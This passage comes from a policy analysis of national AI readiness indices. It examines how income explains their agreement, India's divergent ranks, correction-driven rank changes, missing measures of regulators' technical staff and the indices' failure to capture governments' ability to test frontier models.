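The indices could also agree because they reflect national income, since rich countries tend to have fast networks, educated workers and well-run ministries. Levy Yeyati tests this by regressing each index on the logarithm of income per person, adjusting for Latin America and the Caribbean. Income and region account for 39% of the variation in the Oxford Insights index, 43% in the IMF's, 36% in the Global Index on Responsible AI and 33% in AGILE, but only 3% in Stanford's. A country with twice another's income scores about 5 points higher on both the Oxford Insights and IMF indices.

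These figures are enough to estimate how much of the 0.93 would remain without income and region. On their own, the two factors could produce a correlation of at most √(0.393 × 0.434) = 0.413 between the indices. Removing that amount leaves:

(0.93 − 0.413) / √((1 − 0.393) × (1 − 0.434)) ≈ 0.88

If the regressions are right, income explains surprisingly little of the agreement between the indices. They may understate its role, because the Oxford Insights sample includes 306 "countries" outside Latin America and the Caribbean, far more than exist, so some countries probably appear more than once. But even if each index had a correlation of 0.85 with income, the correlation between the two indices would still be about 0.75 after controlling for income.

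The remaining agreement could come from the capacity to oversee AI, but it is much more likely to come from general state capacity and digital development. The IMF's index doesn't measure the ability to test AI, so a close match with it can't show that the Oxford Insights index does. A better study would control for government effectiveness and internet access as well as income. Levy Yeyati suggests controlling for income and institutional quality in future work.

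### India's two reputations

India ranks 27th of 195 countries in the 2025 Oxford Insights index and 3rd in Stanford's 2025 release. Levy Yeyati's slightly older figures show an even wider range:

| Index | India's rank | Countries ranked | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 4th | 36 | Top 11% |
| Tortoise | 10th | 83 | Top 12% |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 25th | 138 | Top 18% |
| Oxford Insights (2024) | 45th | 188 | Top 24% |
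| IMF | 65th | 174 | Top 37% |
| Going Digital | 25th | 44 | Top 57% |
| AGILE | 34th | 40 | Top 85% |

Levy Yeyati finds that India's rank varies by 61 places across the indices, from 4th to 65th. That comparison is misleading because the lists differ so much in length. India's 34th place in AGILE is near the bottom of the list, while its 65th place in the IMF's index is in the top half. Converting the ranks to percentiles doesn't solve the problem, because AGILE and Stanford leave out most of the countries that India would outrank.

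India's large population explains much of its high rank in Stanford's index. In the 2024 release, India was first for citations of AI conference papers, second for AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and second for its share of social media discussion of AI. These are all totals, which favor a country of more than a billion people. When Fattorini and colleagues divide by population, Luxembourg comes first and Singapore second, and India isn't among the countries they name as doing especially well.

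Telecomlive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* attributes India's lower rank with Oxford Insights to middling governance, regulatory quality and public-sector capability. The January scores partly support this. India scores 96.00 for Policy Capacity, which only four countries beat, and a respectable 79.07 for Public Sector Adoption. But it scores only 64.03 for Governance, and more than 70 countries score higher, including Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. So neither rank, 3rd or 27th, is a good guide to how well India oversees AI. The Governance score is more relevant, although it too comes largely from documents.

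### A ranking corrected after a few weeks

In a footnote to the January version of the 2025 index, Iida and colleagues write that the December version had "incorrect scores and rankings" and that the new one contains validated data, but they don't describe the mistakes there. Oxford Insights had also corrected an earlier edition. Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) replaced the first version of *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* after two weeks because of "minor corrections".

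The 2025 corrections were not all minor:

| Country | December rank | January rank |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6th | 8th |
| South Korea | 8th | 5th |
| Taiwan | 26th | 31st |
| Philippines | 49th | 43rd |
| Vietnam | 57th | 45th |
| Kazakhstan | 60th | 58th |
| Mongolia | 100th | 94th |
| Lebanon | 113th | 117th |

Of the 26 countries with a December rank in the sources below, 21 changed rank in January. The median change was two places and the largest was Vietnam's twelve. The 26 are not a random sample, but they show how much ranks can move when no government has done anything. The December ranks for the Asian countries other than Kazakhstan and Lebanon come from Cruz. Kazakhstan's comes from The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*, and those of Lebanon, Egypt, Djibouti and Syria come from Credit Libanais. The rest come from Ukraine's Ministry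 of Digital Transformation and from Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026), which lists the top three countries.

Rank and score can move in opposite directions. The corrections raised China's score from 75.55 in December to about 76.27 in January, but China fell two places because other countries gained more. Lebanon lost four places after its score fell by about 0.1 point.

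### China's rise and the new method

China's rise from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025 is harder to interpret because the evidence and the method changed at the same time. Iida and colleagues cite real progress, including the DeepSeek and Qwen models and more than $140 billion of state investment in chips. They also report that China published as much AI research in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the EU combined.

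But the new method suits China. It ranks second for both AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion, which together appear to carry half the weight. Its lowest score, 49.02, is for Public Sector Adoption, the pillar closest to the index's earlier focus on using AI in public services. China was already close to the leaders before the change, fewer than 7 points behind 5th-placed Britain in the 2024 edition.

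China's earlier ranks make a sudden improvement look less likely. It ranked 20th in Oxford Insights' *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (2019) and 16th in 2023, then fell to 23rd in 2024, while its AI industry was growing quickly. The seven-place fall and the fifteen-place rise that followed are probably due largely to how the index works. Oxford Insights could show how much the method matters by scoring the 2024 evidence with the 2025 method and publishing the result.

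In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) extended the data for Stanford's tool to 2024 and revised its set of indicators. According to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the number of indicators used for scoring fell from 42 to 23.

The 2024 release ranked Britain 3rd and India 4th for 2023. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reports that the new release ranks them 6th and 7th for the same year. Both countries fell three places, although what they had done in 2023 hadn't changed. India then rose to 3rd for 2024, a gain of four places under the new method but only one from the rank Stanford originally published.

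### How large a difference has to be

Scores are a better guide than ranks because many countries are almost tied. In the January version of the Oxford Insights index, less than one point separates the Netherlands in 4th place from China in 8th, so the order of those five countries means very little. The United States leads France by about 7.6 points, which a few corrections are unlikely to erase. Fattorini and colleagues make a similar point about Stanford's tool, where the top two countries were about 30 points apart but only 9 points separated 3rd place from 10th. They warn that small changes in weights can noticeably change the ranks of countries in the middle and lower tiers.

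The January correction added 12.50 points to the Philippines' Governance score, probably from a single check. Without those points, the country would rank about 53rd in the corrected table instead of 43rd.

The whole correction raised the Philippines' total by almost 3 points, so it is reasonable to treat countries within 3 points of each other as tied. Around the middle of the top 100, every country from Malta (39th) to Peru (60th) is within 3 points of Chile (50th), so a gap of fewer than about ten places there is too small to mean anything. Scores are more spread out further down, so a smaller gap in rank can be meaningful. Cambodia is only seven places above Laos but 4 points ahead.

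These margins apply only within one edition. Between 2024 and 2025, a country could rise even 15 places mainly because the method changed, so the gains of Kazakhstan (16 places) and Ukraine (14) are weak evidence that either government became readier for AI.

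## What the assessments show about technical regulatory staff

None of the usual skills indicators in readiness assessments counts the people who could inspect an AI system for a regulator. The closest measure is a World Bank survey in which data protection authorities report whether they have enough money to hire staff and investigate complaints.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, on AI in developing countries, describes a case that called for technical regulatory staff. A government used an AI system to decide who could receive subsidised grain. The system refused a 67-year-old widow because it confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found that flawed decisions had excluded thousands of people.

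A technical inspector might have found the problem sooner by drawing a random sample of refusals, checking each household's records by hand and working out how often the system had matched the wrong person. Two or three people could do this if they knew how to extract the data and recognise a name-matching error. They would also need access, but the World Bank notes that private vendors may not have to show outsiders their source code or data.

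### What the skills indicators count

UNESCO's questionnaire contains at least a dozen indicators of skills. These are some of the most relevant:

| Indicator | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in data science, machine learning or robotics, per person | Possible recruits | Where they go to work, including abroad |
| AI researchers in universities and public research organisations, per person | Experts a regulator could consult | Anyone the regulator employs |
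| Share of employees who are data scientists | Skills across the economy | Which employers have them |
| AI talent concentration | Share of the country's LinkedIn members with AI skills or AI jobs | Specialists who don't use LinkedIn |
| Contributions to AI projects on GitHub, per person | Programming activity | Ability to test other people's systems |
| Share of job vacancies that require AI skills | Employers' demand | Whether anyone fills the vacancies |
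| Digital skills programme for public employees | Whether training exists | What employees can do afterwards |

Most of these indicators describe the pool from which a regulator might recruit. This is useful because a country that lacks data scientists will struggle to hire them for its central bank. But the indicators barely reflect the regulator's own staff, who are a tiny number compared with the pool. A country of 50 million people might have 1,000 AI researchers in its universities, and its regulator could employ ten technical staff or none without changing that number. If the regulator hired ten of those researchers, the indicator would fall by 1%, even though the country would be better able to oversee AI.

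The vacancy indicator can mislead in a similar way. A rising share of job vacancies that require AI skills suggests a growing AI industry, which most index makers would treat as progress, but it also means that more companies are competing for the people a regulator needs.

UNESCO seems to have intended to cover regulators' staff. It introduces the questionnaire's legal dimension as addressing states' "institutional and human capacity", including their capacity to enforce rules. But under the heading "public sector capacity", UNESCO asks only three short questions, all about programmes to teach digital skills. It does not ask how many people a regulator employs or how many of its posts are vacant, though a national team could volunteer this information.

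Oxford Insights puts human capital in its Development and Diffusion pillar. Iida and colleagues define human capital as having enough skilled people to meet demand from industry, researchers and civil society, but don't mention regulators. Their definition of Governance refers to the public sector's own "practices and structures", which could include the staff of an inspection unit, though a government could also meet that definition with a structure that exists only on paper.

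### What UNESCO's assessments found about skills

In November 2025, UNESCO summarised some of its country findings for a United Nations panel on science and technology. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills and 5% had advanced ones, compared with global averages of roughly 44% and 7.5%. Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development and needed 9 million more technology workers by 2030. In Senegal, women made up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

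These are serious problems for a country that wants to develop AI, but they are weak evidence of how well its regulators are staffed. Even 5% of South Africa's population is about 3 million people, and a regulator might need ten of them. Whether it has those ten depends much more on its budget, pay and recruitment rules than on the national average.

Chile's assessment found gaps in officials' knowledge. This finding comes closer to measuring technical regulatory staff, but it does not show which regulator was short of staff or how many more people it needed.

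The summary shows which skills findings UNESCO considers worth presenting to other governments. Most of these findings concern the whole population, students or researchers, as do most of the skills indicators in the questionnaire. However, the summary was about science and innovation, so UNESCO had little reason to discuss regulators in it, and the national reports are much longer.

### What governments say about their own skills

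The World Bank asked governments directly about AI in its AI and Data for Better Governance Survey. The survey covered 60 economies, according to the Bank's *How are governments using AI?* (September 2026). Respondents included central digital agencies, ministries and the officials who run governments' information systems. The charts in the *World Development Report* use a sample of 57 economies: 12 low-income, 12 lower-middle-income, 16 upper-middle-income and 17 high-income.

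One question was about what might "prevent or limit your government's internal use of AI tools". The possible answers included a lack of talent to design and develop AI and a lack of staff skills to use it. The World Bank reports that data, budgets and talent were the most common barriers in low- and middle-income countries.

This is good evidence that governments find it hard to recruit people who understand AI. But the question covers only the AI that governments use themselves, so the answers don't show whether regulators have staff who can examine, for example, a private lender's model.

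The percentages are also based on few countries. The World Bank reports that 58% of governments in low-income economies saw a lack of AI policies as a barrier. That is seven of 12 governments, so one different answer would change the figure by about 8 percentage points.

The survey is more useful as a list of AI systems that somebody ought to check. The Philippines uses AI to identify taxpayers who may be underreporting their income, and Thailand uses it to detect tuberculosis and lung cancer in chest X-rays. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, an AI system helps mark state examinations. A student who received an unfair mark would benefit if someone outside the education ministry could test the system, but the survey doesn't show whether anyone can.

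Even a regulator with good staff would find some government use of AI hard to inspect. According to the World Bank, 44% of governments' internal use of AI is by individual employees for occasional tasks, such as summarising a document. An inspector working from an official list of AI systems would miss all of this use.

### Why training figures are a poor substitute

Most governments in the World Bank's survey said that training would do the most to help them adopt AI responsibly. Training is also easy to count. In India, officials have access to more than 4,000 courses on the government's iGOT Karmayogi platform, and more than 1.3 million people have completed courses related to AI. The government considers course completion in annual appraisals, so employees have a reason to finish the courses whether or not they learn much.

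The World Bank distinguishes three levels of skill that people often confuse. The lowest is digital literacy, the ability to use ordinary software and data. The next is AI literacy, which means understanding what AI can do and how to interpret its results. The highest is being able to use AI in a particular job, check its output and know when to override it.

Inspecting another organisation's AI system requires more than knowing how to use one. A tax official needs to know when to ignore a fraud warning, but an inspector has to find out how often the warnings are wrong, whether they are wrong more often for some groups, and whether the vendor's own tests would have revealed these problems. An official could complete an AI literacy course and still not know how to begin such an inspection.

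Rich countries also have more general training than specialised training. In the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, 32 of 36 member countries reported programmes to support AI in government. Only 13 offered training on using AI in public services, and 13 offered training on using it in policymaking. An index that recorded only whether a country had a training programme would give nearly all 36 countries full marks.

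Training can increase officials' support for AI without necessarily making them better at checking it. The World Bank describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which deputy ministers who received AI training became more supportive of using AI in policymaking and more likely to set aside money for digitalisation. Their untrained subordinates also became more supportive. This is useful to a government that wants to adopt AI, but a regulator also needs officials who can recognise a bad system, and the reported results don't show whether the deputy ministers could do that.

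### The closest thing to an exception

Data protection authorities are among the public bodies most likely to oversee AI, because AI systems often use personal data. The World Bank's database on digital trade covers 121 economies, and almost all of them have a data protection law. In 43, organisations must tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them. The World Bank also has a tool for studying whether anyone enforces these laws.

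The World Bank's *Global Regulations, Institutional Development, and Market Authorities Perspective Toolkit* (GRIDMAP) sets out a minimum package of laws and practices for emerging markets and developing economies. It assesses the legal framework, institutional arrangements, and implementation and enforcement separately, so poor enforcement is visible even where the law is good. Regulators answer the survey themselves. The first round, in 2025, covered 53 economies, and countries in every income group fell short of the minimum package on implementation and enforcement.

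GRIDMAP's survey also asked each authority whether it had enough money to handle complaints, investigate, hire staff and run training programmes. In low-income countries, 43% of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries.

This is the most relevant evidence on staffing in any of these assessments, because regulators are reporting on their own resources. Their incentive to complain about their budgets probably doesn't explain why the figure is nearly three times as high in poor countries, since regulators in rich countries have the same incentive.

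But it is an opinion about money, not a count of people. The question combines four activities, so an authority that could afford a training course but not an engineer cannot say so. The answer also depends on the authority's ambitions. One that has never considered testing an algorithm may be satisfied with its budget, while a more ambitious one with twice as much money may not be. The 53 probably include few low-income countries, and the question covers data protection in general, of which AI is only a part. It also leaves out central banks, medicines regulators and other bodies that might employ people able to test AI.

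### What can be seen of Kenya's regulator

An outsider can learn a lot about Kenya's regulator without finding out who works there. The government's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) includes the country's results from UNESCO's assessment and the Oxford Insights index, as well as plans for developing talent. In July 2026, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, Kenya's data protection authority, published its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UNDP and Microsoft have created a new training centre for AI skills in Kenya. UNESCO reports that 17% of people in rural areas have internet access, compared with 44% in towns and cities, and that most of the country's nine data centres are in Nairobi.

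A desk researcher could score all of this, but a lawyer could have written the guidance note without help from anyone who can test a model, and the training centre's students may never work for a regulator. The centre's partnership with Microsoft gives it access to expertise, but a regulator would also want some of its staff to learn from people who don't sell AI.

The Commissioner's record of enforcement is better evidence. In 2023, the office suspended Worldcoin's operations over data protection concerns. Worldcoin had been scanning people's irises to give them a digital identity. The suspension shows that the office has legal power and is willing to use it against a foreign company. In early 2026, however, activists asked Kenya's High Court to act against what they consider a rapid rollout of AI without adequate safeguards.

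Regulators elsewhere have acted too. In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission rejected a company's application to monitor its employees with facial recognition, and then restricted the use of biometric data at work. In January 2026, the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's AI assistant, because users were generating sexual content depicting people without their consent.

These cases show that regulators in developing countries can achieve a lot without a large technical team. In Senegal and Kenya, the main concern was whether sensitive data should be collected at all, which a good lawyer can assess. The problem with Grok was visible in its output. But none of these cases shows that a regulator could find a hidden fault, such as a credit model that gives women worse scores than men with the same finances.

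The Philippine case also shows when a government needs technical staff. The government lifted the ban after five days, once xAI had introduced stronger safeguards. To check whether the safeguards worked, testers would have to try many different requests, in several languages, and repeat the tests after each update. The speed of the decision doesn't show how much of this testing the government did.

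### Hiring technical staff and keeping them

The World Bank says governments struggle to recruit digital specialists because of rigid job categories, slow hiring, rules about who can enter the civil service, and pay scales with little difference between the lowest and highest salaries. Under such a pay scale, a ministry may be unable to pay an experienced data scientist much more than an administrator of the same grade. The World Bank is discussing agencies that use AI, but a regulator that follows the same civil service rules will have the same problem.

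Emigration probably makes this worse, and the Caribbean is already losing AI specialists to it. The World Bank finds that demand for new AI skills has risen sharply since 2023 and is concentrated in a few rich countries. An engineer in Jamaica or Ghana may therefore be choosing between working for a regulator at home and earning much more abroad.

The World Bank thinks governments often misunderstand their shortage of technical staff. In its view, agencies that buy AI most need people who can judge a vendor's claims and check a system's results. Governments rarely need the leading AI researchers whose salaries they can't match. The same is true of much regulatory work. A competent statistician can test a credit-scoring model for bias, and most developing countries train statisticians.

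To get around their own hiring rules, some governments have created digital agencies outside the ordinary civil service, while others hire experienced specialists on contract or work with universities and companies. These arrangements can bring in skills quickly, but each has disadvantages for a regulator. A consultant who examines a bank's model may want to work for that bank later, which creates a conflict of interest. The regulator may also lose what the consultant learned about the bank's systems when the contract ends.

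International organisations also lend experts. UNESCO has set up the AI Ethics Experts without Borders network, which it planned to use to help countries complete their readiness assessments. A visiting expert can improve an assessment considerably, but is unlikely to still be in the country six months later to help with, for example, a hospital's complaint about its diagnostic software.

Some countries run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products for a limited period under a regulator's supervision. The World Bank cites an analysis of six AI sandboxes, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, which found them most useful for learning and building capacity. But the Bank warns that a badly designed sandbox can take capacity away from ordinary supervision. If one of a regulator's three inspectors works full time on a sandbox, only two are left for ordinary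 supervision until the sandbox ends.

Small regulators are more likely than large ones to lose a big share of their technical staff in a year. If a regulator has three technical staff and each independently has a 20% chance of leaving during the year, the chance of losing at least one, a third of the team, is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A regulator with 30 such staff has only about a 6% chance of losing at least a third of them. Real departures are often connected, because a pay freeze affects the whole team and a bank that hires one inspector may ask about the others. This makes a small regulator's risk of losing everyone higher than it would be if departures were independent.

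A yearly index is unlikely to reflect the loss of a regulator's three technical staff. If all three resigned in February, the country would still have the same AI law, guidance note and seat on international committees. A researcher looking for documents in the autumn would find them all and give the country the same score as before, even though the regulator had been unable to test anything for more than six months.

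Counting staff once a year would be better but would not fully solve the problem. If the regulator's three technical staff left at the end of February and three replacements started at the beginning of November, a count on 31 December would show a full team. Asking how many months of technical work the regulator had during the year would reveal the gap, because the answer would be 12 out of a possible 36.

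### Would counting staff be worth the trouble?

Index makers have good reasons for not using headcounts. An index of 195 countries needs comparable figures from all of them, and a researcher can confirm that a law exists much more quickly than they can find out how many people across several agencies can test software. Oxford Insights' 15 researchers could not easily make that count for every country. A regulator might also be unwilling to reveal that it has no staff who can do this testing.

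A zero can also mean different things. *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*, a September 2025 article about the country's UNESCO assessment, described Namibia's data protection bill as still a draft. A country without such a law may have no data protection authority to employ technical staff. It needs a different response than a country whose authority has existed for ten years but can't fill its technical posts.

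Countries also organise the work differently. The World Bank doubts that every regulator can build its own AI expertise, and suggests that regulators share centres. A country with six specialists in one centre might have better oversight than a country with eight specialists spread across eight regulators. An index would have to count specialists across the whole government and consider whether regulators could get help from the centre when they needed it.

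The most important objection is that a headcount is a poor measure of quality. Three excellent inspectors may achieve more than twenty poor ones, and governments could easily raise the count by giving existing computer staff the title "AI auditor". The Alan Turing Institute found that even Britain's regulators of health, finance, competition and communications all had limited AI knowledge and skills. These regulators employ many people, so a count of all their staff would not have revealed the problem.

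Even regulators with good staff can fail to change what companies do, and more engineers would not have solved the problems that Italy and Nigeria faced. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing people's data, but the World Bank reports that the fine remains unenforced and the company has not deleted the data. In Nigeria, Meta said it might withdraw from the country after a tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against it in 2025.

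These objections are good reasons not to rank countries by headcount, but weaker reasons not to collect the figure at all. An assessment could define technical staff by what they have done, for example by counting only those who tested an AI system for a regulator in the past year, so that new job titles alone would not raise the number. GRIDMAP shows that dozens of authorities will answer a survey about their work, so adding a question about staff would take little extra effort. The survey could count permanent employees, consultants and people on loan from other bodies separately, since a team of only consultants is more likely to disappear.

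The quality of technical staff matters more once a regulator has some. A regulator with none cannot test a credit model, however good its lawyers are, unless it can borrow people from elsewhere. So the difference between zero and three technical staff is much more informative than the difference between 20 and 23. An index could give full credit for a small working team and little or nothing for further growth, which would also discourage governments from hiring just to improve their rank.

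Researchers could start by comparing the number of technical staff at a few countries' data protection authorities with existing index scores. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, the Philippines and India would be sensible choices. The Philippines scores 83.34 for Governance in the Oxford Insights index, and India scores 64.03. If Governance measures the ability to enforce rules, the Philippines should have more technical staff than India relative to the amount of AI its regulators have to oversee. The researchers would need to adjust for population, because ten inspectors in Brazil serve nearly four times as many people as ten in Kenya.

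Five countries would be too few to show how closely scores and staffing are related in general. With a sample that small, the correlation would have to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.36 for 30 countries. But a single government with a high Governance score and nobody who could test an AI system would be enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee such staff.

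## Whether any index captures the ability to examine frontier models

Frontier scrutiny means examining a frontier model, by testing it or by checking the developer's evidence, well enough to judge its risks independently. This is harder for a regulator than testing a local lender's credit model, because a frontier model does thousands of different jobs, its developer is usually abroad, and a new version may replace it within months. The credit model makes one kind of decision, and records of past applicants show what it decided.

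### What frontier scrutiny takes

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. With an ordinary paid account, its testers can send requests and read the answers, but the developer's safeguards may block the requests that matter most. The testers would then learn how well the safeguards work, but little about what the model could do for somebody who got round them. To find that out, they need a version without the safeguards, which usually only the developer can supply. The exception is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it without asking permission.

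The government also needs people who can design the tests and interpret the results. They have to build tasks that resemble a real break-in but are safe to run and possible to score. They must also know how to get the best performance out of the model, because a clumsy tester will get poor answers and may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. The results mean little without a comparison, such as how far amateurs get with only a search engine. A statistician who can find bias in a credit model could help with much of this, but the team would also need someone who knows how attackers work.

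Rare failures take many attempts to find. If a model agrees to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A tester who stops after 100 attempts without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

The computing cost of examining a frontier model depends on how the testers run it. If a team runs 300 tasks ten times each through the developer's own service, at $2 per attempt, the bill is $6,000. Running a large open-weight model independently takes specialised processors, which the government must buy or rent. Either way, the testers' salaries are likely to cost more than a single round of tests.

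To examine frontier models, a government also needs secure systems, vetted staff and rules about who can read the results. A developer will hesitate to give an unreleased model to a ministry that might leak it, and a detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help an attacker.

Instead of testing a model itself, a government can check the developer's evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These documents describe the tests and protections that developers intend to adopt as their models become more capable. Because they contain plans rather than results, a government would also need to see the records of the tests the company ran and judge whether the tasks were hard enough to reveal a problem.

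Few governments can see such records. According to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), governments often have to rely on voluntary disclosures in inconsistent formats that show little of what happens inside AI systems. To learn more, a government needs either the legal power to demand answers or an agreement with the developer. It also needs a way to act on bad results, because otherwise the developer can ignore them.

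### The UK and EU bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful standard for judging the ability to test frontier models. It is part of the government's science and technology department and opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By its own account, it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in 2025. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models, including OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested with its American counterpart in late 2024, before their release.

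But Britain set up the institute without legal power to demand a model, so a company that disliked its findings could refuse to provide the next one. The institute can advise ministers and publish its results, but it cannot order a developer to change anything.

The European Commission's AI Office is a better standard for legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's online interface or other technical means, including source code.

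Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, so it can't be compared directly with the British institute's technical staff. That year, the Commission also sought outside help to evaluate the risks of advanced models, through contracts worth about €9 million. Hiring outside experts is sensible for a new body, but the office still needs enough people of its own to judge the advice it gets.

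The British institute has years of testing experience, but it can test models only with developers' consent. The AI Office can compel a developer to answer, though it has had its enforcement powers for only a few months. Both have far more money than most developing countries could spend on the same work, so they are examples of what frontier scrutiny involves, not a minimum standard.

### An audit of the indices

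These requirements make a checklist of six items:

- **Access** to the model or to the developer's unpublished evidence.
- **Staff** who can design tests and interpret the results.
- **Computing**, or the money to pay for it.
- **Secure handling** of models and findings.
- **Power** or an agreement to obtain answers.
- **Results**, meaning completed examinations and action on what they found.

A government needs the first five, including access and staff, before it can complete a serious examination, so results are the best evidence that it has them.

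Oxford Insights' Resilience pillar comes closest to covering the ability to examine frontier models. Iida and colleagues, discussing the Pacific, describe the pillar as a measure of how countries are "engaging with AI safety and security". A government can engage with safety by joining a network or signing a declaration, without examining a model. The rules that count towards the Governance score may give a regulator power, but they don't show whether it can use that power on a frontier model.

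Hardly any government was testing frontier models when UNESCO wrote its questionnaire, so it would be unfair to expect the questionnaire to cover such testing.

Even so, only UNESCO's instrument directly measures an item on the checklist, with one question on whether regulators or courts can request information about AI systems and their inner workings. But that question is part of a larger one about laws on harms caused by AI, and it covers only powers "under this law/policy". A central bank's power to demand the same information under banking law might therefore go unrecorded unless the national team mentioned it.

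UNESCO's questions on computing are less relevant. They cover the number of data centres per person and the distance to the nearest one. These measures matter to a company that wants to build AI services, but a team that tests a model through the developer's own service doesn't need a data centre nearby.

UNESCO also has a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, for checking whether AI systems are consistent with its Recommendation. This is closer to scrutiny because it examines the systems themselves. At its concluding workshop, the country team discusses whether to adopt the tool. A later readiness report could record how often the government had used it and with what results.

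The AGILE Index draws on policy documents, governance practices, research outputs and exposure to risk, according to Zeng and colleagues. Research on AI safety shows that a country has people who understand the subject, though they may all work for universities or companies. Exposure to risk is harder to interpret, because a country with many recorded AI incidents might have poor oversight, or just a lot of AI and a free press that reports on it.

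The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI included safety, accuracy and reliability among its subjects. Because the index counts actions as well as frameworks, a government could have gained points for testing a frontier model, but also for holding a workshop on AI safety.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) is more specialised than any of these. It has an indicator for national AI safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortiums, which would count an institute even if it had never tested a model. Its other indicators include laws and technical frameworks on AI safety, publications, patents, recorded incidents, cybersecurity and participation in international work. It also has a category for preventing threats to human existence, but measures this through the engagement of governments and industry.

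This table applies the checklist to all five:

| Instrument | Direct measure | Proxy | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | None | Access (network membership); staff (safety institutes, national skills); computing (national capacity); power (rules and principles) | Secure handling; results |
| UNESCO | Power (whether regulators or courts can request information) | Staff (make-up of AI governance teams); computing (data centres); secure handling (cybersecurity score) | Access; results |
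| AGILE | None | Staff (research output); computing (AI development); power (governance instruments) | Access; secure handling; results |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | None | Staff and computing (institutions and budgets that count as implementation); power (frameworks); results (government actions on safety) | Access; secure handling |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | None | Access (international participation); staff (institutes, publications); power (laws); secure handling (cybersecurity) | Computing; results |

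Of the 30 combinations of instrument and requirement, only one has a direct measure, 18 have a proxy and 11 have neither. The direct measure is of the right to ask for information, which a government could have without using. Some of the entries are judgement calls. Those for Oxford Insights follow its descriptions of the pillars, and those for AGILE follow the kinds of evidence it lists, so a review of every indicator might move an item from one column to another.

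Indices may miss the ability to examine frontier models partly because of how their makers have divided up the subject. Puerta Pereira finds that AI governance indices tend to emphasise legal, regulatory and ethical matters, often in qualitative terms. Adoption indices do measure technical strength, but neither group measures the technical strength of the government's own examiners.

### How much one safety indicator can count

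Even a good indicator of frontier scrutiny would have little effect on a country's total in the Oxford Insights index. An indicator's share of the total is:

pillar weight × dimension's share of the pillar × indicator's share of the dimension

The Resilience pillar appears to carry 10% of the total, compared with 16.7% if all six pillars counted equally. No indicator within it can therefore carry more than 10%. The pillar seems to have two dimensions, one for managing AI's effects on society and one for safety and security. This fits the descriptions of the six pillars, which imply 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2 dimensions, or 14 in total. If the two Resilience dimensions count equally, safety and security carries 5% of the total.

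A single safety indicator could therefore account for at most 5% of the total, and only if it were the sole indicator in its dimension. That is unlikely, because the index has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions, or about five per dimension on average. In a dimension with five indicators, each would account for 0.10 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1% of the total.

On that estimate, a government that built an equivalent of Britain's institute would gain at most 1 point out of 100 from an indicator recording its existence. It could gain the same point by raising its AI Infrastructure score by 4. The institute might also improve the country's other scores, for example if founding it required a new budget or strategy. Still, because the indicator's weight is so small, how well a government can examine frontier models could have almost no effect on its rank.

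### Kenya's 18th place

Kenya ranks 68th overall in the 2025 Oxford Insights index but 18th for Resilience. Its Resilience score of 70.74 is higher than those of Canada (67.57), the Netherlands (66.61) and Israel (61.32). The next highest score in Sub-Saharan Africa is Côte d'Ivoire's 57.53. Iida and colleagues report that Kenya was the only country in the region to belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

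The main report does not give the rule for scoring membership, but the weights limit how much it can have contributed. Suppose membership is a yes/no indicator worth 0 or 100, and all the indicators in its dimension count equally. Kenya's actual total is about 52.55. Without the credit for membership, and with everything else unchanged, it would have scored as follows:

| Indicators in the dimension | Share of the total | Kenya's total without membership | Kenya's overall rank |
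|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 47.55 | 77th |
| 2 | 2.5% | 50.05 | 71st |
| 5 | 1% | 51.55 | 69th |

The last row is the most likely case. If it is correct, membership raised Kenya by only one place overall but added 10 points to its Resilience score. Without membership, Kenya would have ranked about 37th for Resilience and would still have led Sub-Saharan Africa on that pillar, but by 3 points instead of 13.

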